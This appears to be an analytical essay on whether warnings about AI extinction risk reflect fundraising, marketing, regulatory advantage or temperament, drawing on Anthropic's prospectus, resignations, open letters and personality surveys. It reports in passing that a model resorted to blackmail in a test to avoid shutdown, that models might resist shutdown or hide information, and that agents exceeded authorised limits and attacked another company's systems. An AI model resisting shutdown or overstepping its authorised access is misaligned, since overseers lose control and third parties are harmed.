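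An experiment like Jha and Shayo's could avoid many of these problems. Researchers could give randomly chosen people shares in AI companies, give others shares in companies unconnected with AI, and ask both groups how likely they think extinction is and whether they support a pause. If the AI shareholders were more opposed to a pause but gave the same estimates of extinction risk, that would support the narrower version of Sinclair's explanation. A few hundred dollars' worth of shares could not reproduce the pressures on a founder, but the participants would not have chosen their stakes. Researchers could study applicants to safety organisations in a similar way, by recording their fears before hiring decisions and then following both those who get the jobs and those who narrowly miss them.

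## Explaining warnings about AI by fundraising, marketing and regulatory advantage

Some people who warn about AI also sell it, and others work for charities whose donors are afraid of it. Critics say such people might gain from their warnings, which can advertise a product's power to investors and customers, bring grants to a non-profit, or lead to regulation that burdens a company's rivals.

### Baptists, bootleggers and hype

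In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen divided supporters of AI restrictions into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", terms he took from the economist Bruce Yandle. When the United States banned alcohol in 1920, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's comparison, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI will cause a disaster unless governments restrict it, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if restrictions protected them from start-ups and open-source software. He suspected that people who receive salaries or grants to spread alarm about AI are also bootleggers, even if they look like Baptists.

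Andreessen also argued that AI is math and code with no wants of its own, so it will not decide to kill anyone. The comparison with Prohibition does not strengthen this argument, because bootleggers made money whether or not the Baptists were right about alcohol. Andreessen has a financial interest too, since his firm invests in the kind of start-ups he says regulation would harm.

Critics on the left made the marketing explanation popular. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024), describes their argument that executives stir up fear of extinction to make their products seem impressive, or to put off regulation until some unspecified date. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a similar charge against Anthropic in the institute's *AI company Anthropic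 amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She says that the company marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" and has always worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about the harm that present chatbots do.

On the right, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, and in August 2026 he said that Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the office that issues driving licences in many American states. According to Lovely, the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance had already made versions of the argument by 2024.

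These critics disagree about what the companies want. Critics on the left often say companies warn about extinction to avoid regulation, while Andreessen and Sacks think they do it to get regulation. A company could want strict rules about distant dangers and weak rules about present ones. But a critic has to say which rules the company wants, because otherwise supporting a bill and opposing one will both seem to confirm the charge.

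The marketing explanation is ambiguous too, since a company might warn about AI to make its product seem powerful or to make itself seem more careful than its competitors. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. An employer who wants to cut costs may find that prospect attractive. A warning that AI might kill everyone seems less likely to attract customers, though an investor might take it as a sign of how capable the technology will become.

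Each mechanism leads to some expectations about who would warn and what else they would do:

| What the warning brings | Who should be warning | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| A reputation for power | Companies that sell AI or the chips it needs | More warnings before a product launch or share sale |
| Grants | Charities that depend on frequent donations | Less alarm from charities with secure funding |
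| Rules that burden rivals | Large developers that can afford to comply | Support from those developers for strict bills |

### Which executives warn

Lovely tested the marketing explanation by looking at what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and all nine had done well since ChatGPT's release. Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years. Lovely reasoned that if talk of extinction served these companies' interests, their executives should be among those promoting it most.

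Elon Musk was the only current head of such a company who had said explicitly that AI threatens human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with general human abilities. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose hysterical. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it.

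Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told an interviewer in 2023 that humanity might lose control of AI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed a statement that year which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could lead to extinction.

Lovely's findings are strong evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy. They are weaker evidence against the claim that warnings help companies whose value depends mainly on what AI will do. Microsoft and Apple have other products to sell, and a panic about AI could hurt them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had also invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, so they could have benefited from the laboratories' warnings without giving any themselves. But it is still hard to explain why Huang gave no warnings, because Nvidia's value depends heavily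 on expectations about AI.

Executives were divided in much the same way in 2026. Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk called for slower frontier development, while Zuckerberg and Huang argued against a broad slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*.

Many people with no AI company to promote also take the danger seriously. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers, and the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question specified humanity losing control of advanced AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compares this with a recent estimate by an Anthropic employee. Most of the researchers contacted did not answer, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to.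 Even so, the marketing explanation does not apply to most of those who did answer.

### Warnings from before the companies existed

If owning a stake in an AI company caused someone's fear of AI, the fear should have come after the stake. Several founders expressed their fear earlier. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Few academics took the subject seriously then, so writing about it was unlikely to advance his career. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk said in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI, that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

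These dates are less conclusive for Altman and Musk than for Legg. Altman proposed an AI laboratory to Musk within a few months of his blog post, so he may already have been thinking of starting one when he wrote it. Musk had invested in DeepMind before 2014. He said he did so to keep an eye on the technology, but the investment still gave him a stake, though a tiny one compared with the one he has now.

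In 2016, while Amodei was working at Google, he and several co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They discussed accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, and deliberately avoided relying on more extreme scenarios. Like his article about the burning boat, the paper doesn't show that he feared extinction then.

Someone who warned about AI early may still have become more outspoken because of a later financial stake. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei said he had wanted to speak more forcefully as powerful systems came closer. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. His interest in a high valuation and the evidence that AI was improving both increased over those months, so the timing of his statements does not show which made him more outspoken.

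### Which rules the companies supported

In 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should create an agency to license the most powerful AI models. He said the rules should spare smaller companies. But licensing is the classic example of a barrier that protects established firms, and critics who suspect regulatory capture often cite his testimony.

A year later, the companies had a chance to support a strict law when California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it. Andreessen's firm campaigned against it, although few start-ups could have afforded to train a model that the bill covered. The governor vetoed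 it in September 2024.

OpenAI's opposition to the state law is hard to explain if it had warned about AI in order to get regulation. It said it wanted federal rules instead. A sceptic might answer that a large company has more influence over a federal agency, or that companies find it safer to ask for rules that nobody is about to pass. The second answer suggests that OpenAI wanted a reputation for responsibility more than it wanted a law, which would be marketing rather than regulatory capture.

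### Mythos Preview

Anthropic often publishes alarming facts about its own products. It has reported that a model resorted to blackmail in a test to avoid being shut down, and that Chinese hackers used its models to attack foreign governments. CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning* says that these disclosures do not appear to have hurt the company, although they might seem bad for business. Anthropic had 300,000 business customers. Amodei says his concerns are genuine. When critics called Anthropic's approach "safety theater", he replied that people can verify some of its claims now, while others depend on the future.

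In April 2026, Anthropic made a claim that people could verify. It announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. Some critics thought this was a sales technique, since a product too dangerous to sell to everyone sounds very powerful. Altman, whose company sells competing models, called it fear-based marketing.

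The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then examined Mythos Preview. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three out of ten attempts. The institute pointed out that nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test could not show whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

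The institute doesn't sell AI, so anyone who wanted to know whether the model was unusually good at hacking could now rely on the institute's results instead of Anthropic's claims.

But the tests did not show why Anthropic made the announcement, because a true claim can also be good advertising. The decision to withhold the model is also ambiguous. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public, which suggests that it was worried, but it may have gained prestige, and it would have had another reason to limit access if it was short of computing power. An investigator would need the company's internal discussions about the release to find out how much marketing mattered.

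### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he also denied that the warning was a marketing stunt.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Leaving when he did probably cost him a lot of money, because according to Nolan, Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon did still have shares in OpenAI. His post might have raised their value if frightening statements make AI companies look more valuable, or lowered it if the post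 led to strict regulation.

His criticism was more limited than the attention it received might suggest. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared it would as the pressure grew. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called both companies' safety work inadequate but did not call it fake. Someone who cared only about causing alarm would have little reason to make these concessions.

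Colleagues still at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger leads its research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Admitting this does not help a company that sells itself as the careful one, even if an investor might be impressed by a product that could end the world.

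Anthropic's official response read much more like marketing copy. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the benefits and risks.

Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees of AI companies tend to be more concerned about extinction. If he is right, this counts against both kinds of financial explanation. Senior staff usually own more shares, so owning shares does not seem to make them complacent. They could be exaggerating the danger to raise the value of their shares, but Marks was describing what they believe, presumably from talking to them at work. This is only one employee's impression, and an anonymous survey would be better evidence.

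Critics questioned how spontaneous Coxon's campaign was. Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, reported that a communications firm called DEY. had helped arrange his media appearances. According to Asianet Newsable, Pirate Wires had spoken to two people familiar with the matter and seen an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, the day after he resigned. The Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, and Coxon answered, "Not at all."

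If the report is accurate, that answer was misleading at best, and listeners have some reason to trust Coxon less when they have only his word. He might have meant that nobody else was involved in his decision to resign, but Baier had asked about the campaign. The firm's involvement is much weaker evidence about whether his fears are sincere, since people who believe what they say also hire publicists. Its clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who disagree profoundly about extinction risk, so we can't infer Coxon's beliefs from its client list. Hubinger's support also makes it harder to argue that the firm invented the warning.

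Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay that called for the industry to slow down. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days later. Amodei had asked for a slowdown that his competitors would join, so the release was not necessarily hypocritical, though it looks that way. Someone who believed that stopping alone would only let less careful companies take the lead would keep releasing models, and so would someone who wanted credit for proposing a slowdown without having to slow down.

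A coordinated slowdown could also suit Anthropic, because a company near the front keeps its position if everyone slows down together. Accepting a limit that hurt Anthropic more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity. The news agency ANI reported that the company had committed to one of the essay's three steps without waiting for others, by agreeing to let outside evaluators work inside it. This places some burden on the company, but much less than a pause would.

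### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time has to publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would describe the end of civilisation as a risk factor. In the prospectus, Anthropic referred to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and wrote that its models might resist being shut down, hide information or behave in ways that resemble blackmail.

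Journalists emphasized the length of these warnings. Reuters saw the prospectus in September and counted about 80 pages of risks in a main body of 261 pages, compared with 48 pages about the business (report carried by Business Standard). The version that Anthropic later filed publicly had 93 pages of risks out of 335, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This is about 28%, slightly less than the "nearly a third" in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had about 38 pages of risks in a main body of 277, or 14%. Many of Anthropic's 93 pages covered ordinary matters such as keeping key staff and complying with regulations.

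The law gives companies a strong reason to include such warnings. In the United States, investors who lose money can sue a company for leaving an important risk out of its prospectus, and the directors who sign it can be liable too. A company is much less likely to be sued for listing a danger that never happens. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Lawyers would therefore want to mention extinction even if Anthropic's directors thought it very unlikely.

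Before the filing, a website called The State of AI argued that talking about existential catastrophe had so far carried little risk for Anthropic, and that this would change once its officers had to sign a document about it. But leaving the subject out would have been riskier. Anthropic's executives had been warning about catastrophe for years, and an investor's lawyer could have quoted those warnings to show that they knew of a risk they had not disclosed. SpaceX's chief executive has also warned about AI for years, so liability may not explain the whole difference in length. But the two companies' businesses are so different that comparing page counts means little, and OpenAI's prospectus would be a fairer comparison.

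The prospectus was also partly an advertisement. In a letter to investors, the founders wrote that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Anthropic presented this cycle as a reason to buy the shares, but also warned investors that it could pass on flaws that would be difficult to detect.

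Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the sale, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its share price rose 17% on 19 November, the first day of trading. This shows that investors were not frightened away, but it does not show that the warnings attracted them. Investors could see Anthropic's growth, and 17% is close to the long-run average first-day rise for American share offerings in Ritter's data, most of which involved companies that had not warned of extinction. To show that the warnings raised the price, a critic would have to estimate what investors would have paid without them.

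### The MisAnthropic statement

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published an open letter it called the MisAnthropic statement. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 signatories. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accused it of weakening its safety promises and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests.

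Many of the signatories hold the high-risk view and believe that Anthropic is exploiting a real danger. They include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of AI, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Sacks agrees with them about Anthropic's motive, accusing the company of exploiting fear, but he thinks the fear is exaggerated.

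The letter also attracted people from the opposite camp. *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), published in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, lists Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist, alongside the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. Exame notes that the letter accuses the company over its behaviour and is not a technical test of its models.

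Some of the accusations are easy to check. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise may have only ever been marketing, as Khlaaf suggests, or Anthropic may have come to think that a pause by one company would achieve nothing. Either way, the promise was less reliable than it looked, and people who relied on it have good reason to be more cautious about the next one.

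Other accusations depend on how one reads the evidence. Tegmark said Anthropic's leaders warn about self-improving AI in public while boasting about it to investors in private. But the company described the advantage publicly in its prospectus, where it also discussed the dangers. Anthropic said in September that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week went to safety work. Critics may think this is very little for a company that describes the danger as existential. A comparison with its competitors' figures would help.

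According to Mint, the Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic tried to weaken proposed AI laws in California and New York, whereas Sacks says that the company has encouraged too much state regulation. Both could be partly right if Anthropic wanted laws that were strict for others and lenient for itself. Reading the changes it asked for would be the way to find out. An exemption only for Anthropic's way of working would have given it an advantage over OpenAI or Google, but a change that relaxed the rules for every large developer would not have.

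Other holders of the high-risk view have gone further. Elmore, in *Anthropic delenda est*, calls Anthropic perhaps the most insidious AI company because it has spread the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic builds it. Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, calls this "tractability washing", or making a problem look more solvable than it is. If Elmore and Shapira are right, Anthropic benefits from reassuring people as well as from frightening them, by presenting AI as extremely dangerous in other hands and less so in its own. This version of the marketing explanation is more precise, and it fits Anthropic's official statements better than the idea that warning of danger is enough to sell AI. It does not fit Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan.

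The accusers have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, who signed the letter, co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI for a token salary. The centre's political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, the bill Anthropic helped weaken. These interests don't make the charge about the abandoned promise less accurate, since anyone can compare the two versions of the policy.

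An opinion article on the website Dossier concluded that Anthropic and its high-risk critics both want power over everyone else. Its evidence included MIRI's proposal for an international agreement to monitor AI chips. The proposal would give governments a great deal of power, which is a good reason to examine it closely. But people who sincerely expected extinction would also propose strict controls, so the proposal does not show that MIRI's real aim is power. The writer favours open-source AI, and one could as easily accuse open-source developers of wanting power.

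### What warnings cost the people who gave them

A warning is better evidence of sincerity if the speaker gives something up to make it. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 is the most famous example, but he gave up little. He said he was retiring anyway, and he had been wealthy since Google bought his company a decade earlier. He also had little to gain, because he was already one of the most famous scientists in his field and had no organisation to fund. He said that part of him regretted his life's work. A vain man would be unlikely to say that, although a scientist may also take some pride in having made something dangerous.

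Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, risking shares that were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares, so he kept them.

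His refusal is strong evidence that he distrusted OpenAI and wanted to be free to say so, because he had good reason at the time to expect a large loss. He later became well known for his forecasts about AI and started an organisation to produce them, but he could hardly have counted on that in 2024.

Such agreements also make former employees' silence less informative. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's claim that Anthropic put similar hidden clauses in its severance agreements and dropped them only after the public criticism of OpenAI.

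Giving up a financial interest can also be informative. In 2024 Pirate Wires reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety services and might have gained from SB 1047. Hendrycks then gave up his shares and continued to support the bill. If the shares had caused his support, giving them up should have weakened it. He challenged the investors who opposed the bill to sell their own stakes, which would have been a similar but much more expensive test of their sincerity, since Gray Swan was a small start-up.

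Companies can make sacrifices too. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up revenue while competitors were releasing new models, so it probably took the results seriously. It also had commercial reasons for caution, because its agents had attacked another company's systems in July and a second incident could have led to lawsuits or new laws. A company could delay a model that might break into customers' computers without holding any belief about extinction.

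### Donors and subpoenas

Andreessen's suspicion about grants has some basis, because many AI safety organisations depend on a few very rich donors. The largest has been Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whose foundation gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million in 2022. Another is Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. An organisation that told these donors the danger had passed might lose its income.

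The explanation works less well for the donors, who lose money by giving it away. Someone who attributes the charities' alarm to grants still has to explain why the donors were alarmed. The warnings also came before most of the funding. Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of AI in the early 2000s, when hardly anyone would pay for such work.

The fundraising explanation also predicts that organisations with secure funding will sound calmer. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars, so it could pay its staff without using alarming warnings to raise money. Two years later it published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in 2026 Tegmark was urging people not to risk "the lives of their loved ones" by investing in Anthropic. The need for donations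 cannot explain the institute's tone, but one organisation is a small sample, and its leaders may care about influence as well as income.

Some donors also have a financial interest in AI. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. In *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter suggested that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting without them. Tallinn disagreed, but accepted that one could question whether the safety work he had funded made up for the AI development. Organisations that such donors support have taken positions that could lower the value of their shares, which gives reason to doubt that they fund warnings about AI to raise it. The Center for AI Safety attacked Anthropic just before its share sale, and a ban on superintelligence, which several safety groups want, would probably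 make the shares worth much less.

In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas to try to find out who was funding its critics. Musk was suing the company, and it suspected that he was also behind other opposition to its plan to become a more conventional company. It subpoenaed at least seven non-profits, according to NBC News. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena demanding information about Encode's funding and his private messages about SB 53, the California transparency law. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had asked for records of everyone his organisation had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

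OpenAI had some grounds for asking. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the case, and Musk had earlier given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was reasonable to ask who was funding Encode. Calvin and Johnston said Musk was not funding them. It is less clear why OpenAI needed messages about SB 53, which had nothing to do with Musk's lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem "great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

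The demands could also discourage criticism whatever they revealed, since a small charity has to pay lawyers to answer them. This gives OpenAI a possible motive beyond curiosity, which outsiders should examine as they would a payment from Musk. If such a payment had turned up, it would have been a reason to suspect that the critics wanted to help a competitor. A judge would still have had to decide whether the restructuring was legal, based on OpenAI's founding documents and charity law.

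## Explaining either side by temperament

Many people who argue about AI don't own AI shares or depend on donors. When critics can't find a financial motive for an opponent's view, they often explain it by temperament. They attribute the high-risk view to anxiety, pessimism or a weakness for apocalyptic stories, and the accelerationist view to thrill-seeking, ambition, fascination with discovery or a wish to escape death.

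### Diagnosing the other side

A forum post called *Paranoia, cognitive biases and catastrophic thought patterns* attributes extreme predictions about AI to "paranoia, obsessive fear, and worst-case scenario thinking". It argues that many people who expect a catastrophe see AI as a malevolent force, much as patients with persecutory delusions see a conspiracy in harmless events. Freethink's *Technology expert tells us why the AI “doomer” narrative is all wrong* is less clinical, describing "doomerism" as the result of people in closed groups amplifying one another's fears of killer robots.

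But malevolence is not part of the usual argument. The program that steered the burning boat in Jack Clark's example had no ill will, and it still did something its makers did not want. The post's better point is that many of the dire warnings people once gave about cloning, genetic engineering and early computers proved overblown. Readers can check that record, and consider whether AI resembles those technologies, without deciding whether anyone is paranoid.

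The motives that critics attribute to accelerationists would affect their views on AI in different ways. A thrill-seeker might underrate the danger, or might see it clearly and not mind. An ambitious founder might want powerful AI only if he builds it himself, and so want his competitors to slow down. Someone who hopes that AI will cure ageing has a reason to want it soon, but also a reason to make sure that it doesn't kill her first. Many people who hold the high-risk view share this hope, so they hold that view despite having a motive to conclude that AI is safe enough to build.

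### Hinton and Musk on their own motives

Some people have described such motives in themselves. At a conference in 2015, Geoffrey Hinton told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet" (Khatchadourian, 2015, *The Doomsday Invention*).

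Hinton's admission was unflattering, so he probably meant it. But his love of discovery explains why he did the research, not how dangerous he thought it was. His curiosity had not made him optimistic, since he already expected governments to misuse the results. At the time, he also thought AI would not arrive before 2070. If he was just as curious in 2023, when he began to warn that AI might soon escape human control, curiosity cannot explain why he changed his mind.

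Elon Musk made a similar remark in July 2025, when his company xAI demonstrated its chatbot Grok 4. He predicted that an intelligence far greater than our own would most likely be good for humanity. He then said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility of a bad outcome, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Fortune, 2025; Béchard, 2025, *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*).

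Musk has warned about the danger for years, and he did not deny it here. He said he could live with it, which is a statement about what he wants, although a critic could cite it as proof that accelerationists are thrill-seekers.

Some people do not have the temperament that these explanations would predict from their opinions. In January 2024, Hinton gave a lecture to a University of Chicago course called "Are We Doomed?" Galchen (2024), in *Are We Doomed?*, describes him as "cheerful and expansive" while apparently certain of disaster. He told the students that he had timed his life perfectly because he would die before the end. In a forum discussion called *How much do personal biases in risk assessment affect*, one participant who rated the risk from AI as extremely high by the general public's standards said that he was very low in neuroticism. He used to play poker for a living, and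 he enjoyed climbing and scuba diving. Hinton may have been joking to cover his fear, and refuting a claim about averages would take a larger sample than two people.

### Personality and attitudes to AI

Most of the research uses questionnaires that measure neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel other unpleasant emotions. *GAAIS-J*, a study of a Japanese questionnaire about AI, found that neuroticism correlated at 0.14 with negative attitudes and −0.17 with positive ones. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.) Positive attitudes correlated more strongly with openness to new experiences, at 0.30, and with conscientiousness.

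A correlation of 0.14 is small. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 55% of the more neurotic half of the population will be more negative about AI than the typical person, compared with 45% of the calmer half. Likewise, a critic who knows only that someone is more negative about AI than the typical person, and guesses that they are more neurotic than average, will be right about 55% of the time.

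The direction of the relationship also varies. *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* reports a correlation of −0.26 between neuroticism and negative attitudes among 253 students in China, which would suggest that the more anxious students minded AI less. Oddly, though, openness and agreeableness went with both more positive and more negative attitudes in that study. Some questionnaires score the negative items in reverse, so that a high score means a less negative attitude. If this one did, the result would agree with the Japanese study's.

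Disliking chatbots is different from expecting them to end the world, so these studies are only indirectly about the high-risk view. One study, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, did ask about catastrophe. In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked 402 American adults to rate statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and most disagreed with that one. People who were more neurotic or lonelier tended to view AI's large-scale impact less favourably, while those who were more agreeable, more sociable or more familiar with technology tended to view it more favourably. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, gives the direction of these relationships but not their size. The measure of how people viewed AI's impact also combined several questions, so the result does not show that anxious people are especially likely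 to expect a takeover.

*Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* used a separate scale for seeing ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. Among the women in its samples, those who were less extraverted were more likely to hold this view. Earlier research had suggested that introverts were more forgiving of AI's faults, so findings are not yet consistent even in the more relevant studies.

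People's worries about AI tend to go together. In October 2025, Travis M. asked Americans about 16 concerns and found an average correlation of 0.48 between them (*Study Report*). A single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. That factor could be an anxious temperament, but it could also be distrust of AI companies or a habit of giving high ratings to everything. The other half depended on the particular concern. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, described in Neuroscience News, people were much more worried about AI's immediate harms than about existential risk. If they were only expressing general dread, they would have had little reason to distinguish between the two.

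### Willingness to take risks

The largest study of temperament and AI concerns willingness to take risks. *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2024) describes a survey of 11 American adults a day, whose results now cover 8,551 respondents up to May 2026. Respondents rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and their agreement with "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a scale that Jones converts to −3 to +3. Each extra point of willingness to take risks went with 0.2 points more support, so people at opposite ends of the risk scale differed by about 2 points on average. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.28, twice the Japanese correlation for neuroticism. People who were not at all willing to take risks were roughly neutral about AI.

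Temperament does not explain the change in opinion over those two years. Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days of the survey to 0.46 in the last 30. People's willingness to take risks would have had to fall by about 2.6 points out of 10 to account for this, which is very unlikely for a personality trait. More likely, people were reacting to something they had seen or read about AI. Jones found, for example, that respondents increasingly mentioned AI's use of water and electricity.

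His data can also be used to test whether people support AI because they hope to escape death. If they do, older people should be keener, since they have less time to wait for a cure for ageing. Each extra decade of age went with only 0.04 points more support. The test is crude, because many older people have never heard that AI might extend their lives, and younger people may have other reasons to be unhappy about AI, such as their job prospects.

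Jones measured support for AI, which depends on what people want as well as on what they expect. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study of 543 people, came closer to measuring expectations by examining reluctance to consider gloomy views of AI. The researchers expected people who disliked risk to show less of this reluctance, and were surprised to find that risk aversion and reluctance were more or less independent. The samples and questions differed from those in Jones's survey, so the comparison is only suggestive. But both results would make sense if a taste for risk affects whether people want AI developed more than it affects their willingness to think about what could go wrong.

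None of this tests thrill-seeking directly, because someone willing to take risks in business may hate roller coasters. There has also been little research on how general optimism relates to views about catastrophe. *The mediating role of positive orientation* examines a favourable outlook on life as a link between personality and attitudes to AI, but it too covers attitudes to AI in general rather than views about catastrophe.

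### Apocalyptic beliefs

The idea that the high-risk view is a form of apocalyptic thinking has better evidence behind it. *End of world beliefs are common* reports that a third of Americans believe the world will end within their lifetime. The social psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues surveyed 1,409 American adults about such beliefs and global threats, including unregulated AI. According to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, people who thought the end was near and people who thought humans would cause it both rated the threats as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against them. These beliefs predicted how serious people thought the threats were even after the researchers controlled for neuroticism.

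Part of this result is nearly true by definition. Someone who believes that humans will destroy the world must think that something humans do is very dangerous, and AI is one of few candidates. To show that the belief distorts judgement, a critic would have to find people who first expected the end of the world and only later decided AI would cause it. Non-religious people also thought the end was further off than religious people did. So a critic who compares a secular computer scientist to a preacher of the apocalypse is comparing him to people whose beliefs he is less likely than average to share.

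### Studies of experts

Critics mostly discuss the temperaments of researchers, executives and campaigners, who may differ from the public in many ways. No published study appears to measure AI experts' temperaments and compare them with their estimates of catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) instead relates experts' opinions to how familiar they are with AI safety ideas, and *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* considers their age, field, type of employer and citation record.

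Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, measured the personality traits of about 125 alignment researchers. But most alignment researchers already take the risk from AI seriously. To test whether temperament explains that view, a study would need to compare their personalities with those of sceptics who know as much about AI.

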